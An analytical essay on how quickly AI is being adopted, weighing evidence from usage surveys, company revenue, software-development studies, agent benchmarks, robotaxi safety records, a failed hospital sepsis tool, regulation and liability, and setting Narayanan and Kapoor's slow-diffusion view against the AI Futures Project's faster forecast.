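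Among computer and information research scientists, 87% use AI, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. That gap is to be expected for a technology used on screens, but other differences are harder to predict from what AI can do. "Exposure" scores, which are researchers' estimates of how much AI could help with each job, explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with a predicted 61%, perhaps because they handle confidential records. Special education teachers, who have more freedom in how they work, use it about twice as much as common scores predict.

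The example of the medical secretaries fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions limit AI use more than capabilities do. The AI Futures Project replied that people adopt AI quickly when they don't need permission, which fits the example of the teachers.

AI companies also have records of what people type, and researchers have sorted conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into work tasks. When Bick and colleagues compared the results with one another and with their own survey, no two of the four sources agreed well (every correlation was below 0.4). They think the main problem is that whoever sorts a conversation usually doesn't know the user's job. If a lawyer asks for help with a contract, the conversation looks like editing. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations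 of only 2.4% of workers. Chat records are better at showing basic activities, and writing is the most common one both there and in earlier rounds of the survey. The records cannot show how far AI has spread because they leave out people who don't use it.

International comparisons have similar problems of definition, but early differences between countries were large. In an April 2024 Reuters survey cited by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 18% of Americans used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with less than 10% of people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan and Britain.

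### What the revenue figures add

The amount customers now spend is the strongest evidence against shallow use. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's securities filing, which Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But the share of American work hours saved by AI rose by only a fifth from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

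Some of Anthropic's twelvefold growth probably came from taking business from rivals. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, and more businesses now pay Anthropic than any other provider. Some of the growth came from other countries. A company can also earn much more from the same number of customers if a few of them use AI very heavily. AI companies charge businesses largely by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a program that works on software all night can use far more tokens than a person typing questions. Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, could by itself justify the industry's investments.

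Revenue does not show whether customers get their money's worth. Firms may be experimenting, or buying AI because their competitors do. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% in one quarter to about 47% in the next. Another year of figures should show how much of the spending was experimental, because firms that gained nothing will have had time to cancel.

### Two readings of the same numbers

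Generative AI can be both the fastest-spreading technology on record and a cheap tool that most people use lightly. Both descriptions can be true now, but they imply different forecasts. If people use it lightly because it is new, use should deepen as they learn. If they use it lightly because it helps with only a small part of most jobs, or because employers have not reorganised around it, the number of users could keep rising without much effect on the economy.

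The time saved per user is the most useful figure for telling these apart. A rough estimate is the share of all work hours saved divided by the share of workers who use AI for their job, both taken from Bick and colleagues' series.

| | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 31.0% | 45.2% |
| Work hours saved, across all workers | 1.41% | 2.17% |
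| Work hours saved per user | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The time each user saved in a 40-hour week rose from about 1.8 hours to 1.9 during 18 months in which AI systems improved greatly. Nearly all of the growth in total time saved came from new users. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that better models alone will not change work very much.

The average could understate how much experienced workers use generative AI, because newcomers probably start with a few simple tasks. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. These early users may have been keener from the start, but the economists also found that circumstances that lead people to use AI at work make them more likely to use it at home, which suggests that they learn from experience. A survey that followed the same workers from year to year could settle the question,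 but this one draws a new sample each round.

The questions may also miss the heaviest use. The highest answer for time saved is "more than 4" hours a week, so a programmer who saves 30 hours gives the same answer as one who saves five. The question about hours of use covers only time spent "actively using" AI, so a programmer who gives an AI agent a day's work and then goes to a meeting might report ten minutes. These limits mattered little in 2024, when most people were typing questions into a chatbot, but they matter more now that agents can finish a day's work by themselves. They could help explain why spending has grown so much faster than reported time savings.

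## Why firms gain slowly, and whether AI agents change that

If an insurer gives its claims handlers a chatbot, they will probably write letters faster. But the insurer may not settle claims any faster, because each letter still waits three days for a supervisor's signature. To settle claims faster, the insurer would have to decide which letters can go out unsigned, train staff to catch the chatbot's mistakes, and tidy up records that only its older employees understand. Economists call such changes complements to the technology, because the changes and the technology make each other more valuable.

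A firm that buys the technology without the complements gets only part of the benefit, as factory owners did when they attached electric motors to old shafts. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found a similar pattern in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should have their earliest and strongest effects. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots and also provided training and a company version, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Part of the difference may arise because employers whose staff are already keen on chatbots have more reason to invest in them.

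### The productivity J-curve

Complements cost money before they earn any, and national accounts miss much of the spending. If the insurer's staff spend a year redesigning how they handle claims, statisticians count the hours worked but don't record the improved process as an investment, as they would a new building. In Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's model of a new general-purpose technology (*The Productivity J-Curve*, 2021), official statistics understate productivity growth while firms are building these uncounted assets, and overstate it later, when the assets pay off.

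Suppose the insurer has 100 staff, each producing one unit of settled claims a year. It moves ten of them to the redesign for two years, and each adds one unit a year to the value of the new process. Their work makes the claims staff 5% more productive than at the start in year 2, and 10% more productive than at the start in year 3.

| Year | Staff on claims | Staff on redesign | Claims output | Output per worker, official | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
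|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 94.5 | 0.945 | 1.045 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The official figure falls by 10% in year 1, although nobody has become less productive. It then rises by 16% in year 3, when the true improvement is about 5%. The final gain of ten units also overstates the benefit, because the insurer now owns a process that cost 20 units to build. If interest and upkeep come to 15% a year, they take up three of the ten extra units.

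When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors corrected American data for uncounted investment associated with computer hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. That suggests the early part of the productivity J-curve, when official figures understate productivity growth, can last for decades.

Weak productivity figures today are therefore equally compatible with large gains from AI later and with no gains, because an insurer whose redesign fails has the same bad first year as one whose redesign succeeds. Economists have to look inside firms to tell the two apart.

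### Writing software and shipping it

Software development is good to study because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit", then submits a "pull request" to add them to the shared program. A colleague normally reviews the request, and the team eventually publishes a "release" for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and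 releases by 30%.

The economists explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. A simplified version with one stage is:

*Y* = 1 / ∛(½/*X*³ + ½/*H*³)

Here *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* is finished software. All three start at 1. The cubes come from the economists' estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. If code rises by 180%, so that *X* is 2.8, finished software rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so an AI that writes code better would add little at this point. Better review would add much more. If AI also doubled what people get done in review and release, with *X* still at 2.8, finished software would rise by 127% from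 its starting level.

Users have so far gained less than the release figures suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had risen since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could provide some of the benefit.

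### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order.

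Only part of that increase clearly came from AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compared developers with colleagues who were not using AI in the same month, was a gain of 46%. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. Because developers chose when and how much to use AI, none of these methods could establish the exact size of the gain.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and further gains came as their use accumulated. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be because very productive people use AI more. AI users did not clearly pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

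The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers probably weren't gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the gain to extra working days. Spending on the main coding tool, Claude Code, grew much faster than output, from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. This may help explain why AI companies' revenue has grown so much faster than the time their customers say they save.

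The company got past the bottleneck in review by relying more on AI reviewers and less on human ones. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring about obvious faults, but it is little evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain in five years.

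The setting was favourable, with no limits on spending and managers who wanted AI to succeed, yet doubling output took ten months. That is still far less than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and the company did not have to wait for its buildings to wear out.

In a well-known METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the follow-up was hard to run because many developers would no longer work without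 AI. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, since the developers and tasks missing from the trial may be the ones that benefit most.

### Jobs and pay

If AI makes workers more productive, their pay or working hours might change. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey to official records and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours as of December 2024. This held even for daily users and people who reported large time savings.

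The earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3% and found that little of the gain led to higher wages. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few moved to affect the average.

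The economists also examined whether AI is closing off entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found a sharp fall since 2022 in the employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. Denmark had a similar fall, but workplaces that promoted chatbots did not cut young workers any more than other workplaces did, which makes it less likely that chatbots caused the Danish decline.

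Comparing AI users with non-users cannot detect an effect that reaches both. For example, jobs may disappear at a firm that doesn't use AI because it loses customers to one that does. The larger limitation is that the records stop in December 2024, so they contain almost no evidence about today's agents.

### Why cheaper drafting need not mean cheaper law

Removing bottlenecks lets a firm produce more software, but in law it may only make lawsuits longer. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes that clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI makes the outputs cheaper, but the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on doing better than the other side, which also has AI.

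Suppose each side in a lawsuit files ten motions at $5,000 each, and AI cuts the cost to $1,000. If neither side files more, each saves $40,000. But either could gain an advantage by filing more, and the other would have to respond. If both end up filing 50, productivity measured in motions rises fivefold, but each side still spends $50,000, neither has gained an advantage, and the judge has 100 motions to read instead of 20.

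Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents became digital. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during a stage called discovery. Computers made documents easier to search but also multiplied them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting too many or handing over too many. Large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues accept that there is too little evidence to tell how much of this increase digitisation caused. Contracts have also grown longer. Merger agreements went from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, though some of the extra pages may protect clients from real risks.

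The need for human judges is another limit. The essay cites one estimate that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold, and someone has to decide those cases. Courts could let AI decide more of them, but the essay opposes replacing human judges, partly on moral grounds, and acknowledges that its preference for human involvement is a value judgement. This bottleneck will therefore last only as long as enough people share that preference.

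The argument is weaker where nobody is on the other side, as when someone writes a will, or where one side currently does nothing. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, often in cases with little merit. A single competent reply would help them a lot, and a chatbot could help to write it, but rules against practising law without a licence may prohibit such help.

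States can change those rules. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses licensed under the new system grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah, which had access to the same AI, ran a similar experiment but then tightened its conditions, and its number fell from 39 to 11.

### An agent as a new employee

The opposing case is that firms can adopt AI with less reorganization than electric motors required. A factory built around a steam engine had no good place for small motors, but an office is already designed for workers who read instructions, use ordinary software and report to a manager. The AI Futures Project argues that AI fits into existing work because it resembles a junior colleague. If an agent can open the same programs and follow the same manual as a new claims handler, the insurer has already paid for most of the complements the agent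 needs.

Agents also have an advantage over new employees because they can be copied. The insurer in the example above has to train each claims handler separately, but once one agent has good instructions and notes, the insurer can run a thousand copies of it the same afternoon. If agents also did the redesign, the insurer could leave all 100 staff on claims, and the dip in year 1 would largely disappear.

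Narayanan is unconvinced. In his July 2026 keynote, he pointed out that factory owners had hoped electricity would be a "drop-in replacement" for steam, but it was not. The comparison is imperfect because the electric motor replaced an engine, while an agent would replace a person. His more practical objection is that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing work where mistakes have serious consequences.

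Copying also has a limit. A firm that hired a thousand capable people would still have to decide what they should do and check that they did it. How much these limits matter depends partly on the kind of work.

### Rewriting old programs

Firms often change slowly because they depend on old software that people are afraid to modify. AI helped little with older code in a study by He and colleagues, but a company could have agents replace an old program instead of editing it.

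AI agents should be unusually well suited to rewriting old software in a modern language. The old program already specifies what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Nobody has to ask customers what they want, and if the work goes well, users notice little change. An insurer that rewrites its claims system this way can redesign its work more easily, but it still has to decide how to organize that work, including who signs the letters.

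### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs without such an answer key. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare each result with a professional's, and the main score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

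The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. The top score rose sixfold in about eight months, though better software around the models contributed to the gain.

These projects should be a favourable test of the view of agents as employees. Like an agent, a freelancer gets a written brief, works alone and sends back a file, and the client does not have to reorganise anything. Agents still failed at five in every six projects, so the main obstacle at that point was their limited ability.

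Agents can also be close to worth using even when their success rate is low. The Decoder puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, or $600 each. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $60 in labor. A client with 100 projects could pay freelancers $60,000 to do them all, or try the agent on every project and pay freelancers to redo the failures.

| Agent's success rate | Total cost of trying the agent first | Saving |
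|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $66,500 | None (costs $6,500 more) |
| 15.8% | $58,520 | 2.5% |
| 50% | $38,000 | 37% |

With these invented costs, the agent starts to pay for itself at a success rate of about 13%. A sensible client won't use it below that rate, so improvements have no economic effect until the agent reaches the threshold, after which each one saves money on every project. Years of low adoption in a line of work are therefore poor evidence that adoption will stay low, which is one reason to favour the AI Futures Project's view.

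Most of the cost of trying the agent comes from checking its work. If the agent could reliably identify which of its results were good, the client could skip the checks, and the saving at a 15.8% success rate would rise from 2.5% to about 12%.

### How dependable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured, among other things, whether agents detect their own failures. Their study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, is the source of the reliability figures in Narayanan's keynote. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files.

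They ran each task five times to measure consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds at the same seven tasks in ten and always fails the other three therefore scores 1, while one with a 70% chance of success at every task scores 0.16.

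Reliability as a whole lagged behind accuracy, but some parts of it improved more than others:

| Property | What happened in newer models |
|---|---|
| Getting the same result each time | Little improvement, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Coping with a reworded request | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Stating a realistic level of confidence | Clear improvement |
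| Telling its own successes from its failures | Better on customer service, no better on general tasks |
| Keeping to rules, such as checking a customer's identity | Clear improvement, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

An agent may correctly estimate that 80% of its results are right but be unable to identify which ones. A client with 100 projects would then still have to check them all.

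The overall score probably makes agents look somewhat less useful than they are, because it also rewards taking the same steps and using the same resources each time. Many employers would not mind if a good employee reached the right answer by a different route. Consistency must also rise eventually if accuracy keeps rising, since an agent that succeeds at a task 99% of the time scores 0.96 for consistency. The gap between capability and reliability is real, but greater capability can partly close it.

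Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. That leaves open how long firms will keep people checking agents' work. By April 2026, the software company that He and colleagues studied was letting about a third of its changes through without human review. It could take this risk because a programmer can usually reverse a bad change. It is harder for a bank to recover money sent to the wrong account.

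## High-stakes uses: slow feedback, regulation and liability

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads more slowly where mistakes are hard to undo. Each trial puts someone at risk, so people have to learn in small steps, and the law often requires evidence before they can take the next one.

### Learning on public roads

Self-driving cars improve through a feedback loop in which better software lets a company drive in harder conditions, which provides better data for improving the software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours, but self-driving cars have needed about two decades because a company can expand each round of driving only as far as the safety of the previous round justifies.

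This takes so long because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of crash *r* times per mile. A fleet that is just as safe would have a probability of e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without one, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*r*. Judging by figures that the robotaxi company Waymo published in September 2026, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates. A fleet could therefore show that it was safer by driving about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads, so the same test for deaths takes 250 million miles. A fleet that has even one fatal crash needs more miles, and every major software change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence.

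Waymo has only recently driven that far. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened to the public as a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver in February of that year, almost 14 years after the project began. It had driven about 50 million by the end of 2024 and more than 300 million by late October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

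This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a dangerous technology can take a long time to become usable. But it also shows that growth can be steep once a company has the evidence, so a slow start is a poor guide to the pace afterwards. By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, though its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

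### How safe the robotaxis are

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

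On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in overall crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more crashes. Waymo's own analysis of 270 million miles up to June 2026 gives a similar reduction in injury crashes, 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

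These results apply to taxis in selected areas, and cars that can drive anywhere would need different evidence. Auto Service World points out that the IIHS comparison left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

Rare situations also remain difficult. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past after slowing or stopping. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had fixed the software in all affected cars by mid-November 2025. A year later, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens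 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The AI Futures Project expects future systems to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with faults like this one. Engineers would still need time to confirm that a fix worked, because such encounters are rare.

### Does the safest company win?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition between self-driving companies has rewarded caution. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both failures.

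"AI as Normal Technology" is probably right about Cruise, since a company cannot run a taxi service without a licence. But its general rule is based on very few companies, and money is another possible explanation, because a company with enough backing can afford to be both patient and careful. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, and Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February.

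Tesla, the fourth company in their comparison, is a harder case because it has been aggressive and is still expanding. In July 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total had passed one million by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Tesla's new driverless Cybercab then had eight crashes in about two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The company's driver-assistance systems, which require a person to keep watch, were in use in a record 236 crashes in July, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026).

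These numbers don't show whether Tesla is more dangerous than its rivals, because American companies have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Passengers can't reward the safer company if they can't tell which one it is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that consumers find safety hard to judge and expect regulators to fill the gap. Regulators could start, at little cost, by requiring every operator to publish its mileage.

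### A sepsis tool that failed in hospitals

Slow feedback can also hide that a product doesn't work. Epic, which supplies hospitals with medical record systems, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The tool appeared accurate when Epic tested it on past records, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

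Suppose 100 patients in the records had sepsis and doctors had already started 60 of them on antibiotics. A program that flagged everyone on antibiotics would seem to catch 60 cases, but it would be useless in a working hospital because doctors already know about those 60 and need help with the other 40. Statisticians call this error leakage because information about the outcome has leaked into the data used to predict it.

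In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of the tool on about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. The tool missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The Knight Institute essay uses the case to explain why hospitals should be wary of complex models, because when a model has hundreds of inputs, nobody may notice that one of them reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

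Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 prediction tools and found that most use old statistical methods, which they see as a sign of the same caution. The usual method is regression, which multiplies a few chosen facts about a person by fixed weights and adds up the results. They found few tools that use more complex methods and none that use transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots.

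The Knight Institute essay treats safety as a major reason for this delay, but the survey alone cannot establish that. Complex models may offer little improvement when an agency has only a few facts about each person and the future is hard to predict. If so, agencies lose little by keeping their old methods, and the fact that they keep them is weak evidence of how long they would take to adopt a clearly better tool.

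### What the law requires before use

American law requires very different evidence in different industries. The maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while the riskiest devices need their own clinical evidence. This system suits products that stay the same, but AI software changes often, so the FDA now also lets makers submit a plan for future changes instead of applying again for each one.

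Aircraft makers have to meet a much stricter standard. If a system's failure could bring down an airliner, the maker has to show that it should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would need 250 years to fly that many hours. Makers therefore cannot rely on testing alone, and regulators also examine how each part of the software follows from a stated requirement. That is difficult with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers that nobody wrote. According to the Knight Institute essay, aviation regulators have held AI to their existing standards instead of lowering them to encourage adoption.

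Cars need no such approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect, and states decide whether driverless taxis may carry passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach light-touch and think it has played a small but helpful role. If they are right, robotaxis took so long mostly because learning to drive safely was difficult, and the law added little delay. In aviation, by contrast, the law could hold back an AI system for years after engineers believed it was safe.

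The European Union's AI Act covers many industries and places strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who receives public benefits. The system's maker has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

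Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such categories are too broad. A benefits office might use AI to decide who gets money or to turn scanned letters into text, and the two carry very different risks. The Act does exempt some narrow procedural tasks, which answers part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against laws that treat every decision as either fully automated or not. If an office that reviews a sample of its AI's decisions faces the same paperwork as one that reviews none, it has less reason to review any.

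### Who pays when something goes wrong

When a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system and a patient is harmed, the patient will usually sue the doctor or the hospital, because they are responsible for the treatment even if they relied on AI. The patient can also sue the software's maker, but has to show that a defect in the software caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor consider liability better suited to AI than rules that require people to predict the risks in advance, though they note that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

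Courts have so far mostly held people and companies responsible for the AI they use or sell:

- In 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
- In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
- In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in which a driver was using its Autopilot system. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

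A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so its operator has a strong reason to be careful. Software makers will also face more claims in Europe. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will treat software as a product, so anyone injured by a defect can claim without proving that the maker was negligent.

Liability slows adoption much less where nobody can trace the harm. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish what happened, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social media feeds run on a form of AI that has reached huge numbers of people, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their forecast of slow adoption in high-stakes work is therefore most likely to hold where failures are visible.

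Some insurers are working closely with Waymo, which has studied its safety record with the reinsurer Swiss Re and is preparing for Europe with Allianz Partners. Others want to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The difference makes sense for insurers, because Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of claims history while a chatbot that advises customers has almost none. But a firm that cannot buy insurance may decide not to use the chatbot, and then nobody collects the claims history that insurers need.

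### Chatbots without approval

Doctors can ask a general chatbot about a patient without waiting for the FDA to clear it. The FDA judges a product largely by what its maker intends it for, so a company can usually offer such a chatbot without clearance as long as it doesn't market it for diagnosis. The AI Futures Project, one of whose members is a doctor, considers second opinions from a chatbot a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score.

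In the surveys that the group cites, most doctors and legal professionals used AI. The surveys date from 2025 or earlier, so present use is probably higher. The Knight Institute essay claims that there have been no examples so far of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. The surveys conflict with this claim if adoption means letting AI influence a decision, which has spread very fast, but not if it means letting AI make the decision, since a doctor who asks AI for a second opinion still decides.

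A reasonable test of whether AI use is consequential is how often it changes a decision. Suppose the doctors at a large hospital check 100,000 treatment plans a year with a chatbot and change 1% of them because of it. A thousand patients then receive different treatment, even though a doctor approved every plan. Nobody seems to know the true percentage. A survey that asks doctors whether they use ChatGPT cannot measure it, because a doctor who uses it daily for difficult cases and one who uses it once a month to look up a dose would both answer yes.

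On balance, informal use is good evidence that the law does not slow AI in high-stakes work as much as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Slow feedback is harder to avoid than legal restrictions. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's tool because it recorded every alert, so they could compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. When a doctor consults a chatbot on a phone, the hospital has no such record. It may take years for anyone to notice that the advice is wrong in one case out of 50, and even if the advice is excellent, the hospital has no evidence to justify letting AI do more.

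Government caution about chatbots can even push people towards informal use of AI. New York City's chatbot for businesses made headlines for telling them to break the law, and the city had evidently not tested it enough. Governments have good reason to avoid repeating that. But tax and welfare rules are complicated, and people who cannot get help from an official chatbot often ask a commercial one instead. The government then avoids blame for wrong answers without preventing them, and loses the chance to see which rules confuse people.

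### Rules that speed adoption

Regulation can also make a technology spread faster. Before 2016, American businesses that wanted to use small drones did not know which laws applied. The Federal Aviation Administration then set clear requirements, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. The federal ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people trust online contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor take these cases to show that governments do not have to choose between regulating a technology and letting it spread.

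In both cases the technology already worked and the obstacle was legal uncertainty. A clear rule would not have fixed Epic's sepsis tool, but it could do much more for hospitals whose doctors already use chatbots privately, by stating which uses are acceptable, what records to keep and who is liable. Hospitals could then bring that use into the open and find out whether it helps patients.

Stock markets are a precedent for regulating a technology after its adoption. Automated trading was widespread by the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. High-frequency trading probably contributed, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. This worked because the losses were limited and the market recovered the same day. A hospital could similarly adopt an AI that drafts letters to patients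 and add safeguards as problems appear, but it would need evidence before adopting one that sets doses.

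## AI that automates AI research

An AI company can use a new model in its own research without anyone's approval. Its engineers know how the model works, can start using it before any customer does, and can rebuild their tools around it the same day. A failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than harming anyone. The AI Futures Project therefore expects these companies to avoid most of the delays that other adopters face, and it considers the speed of self-improvement its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

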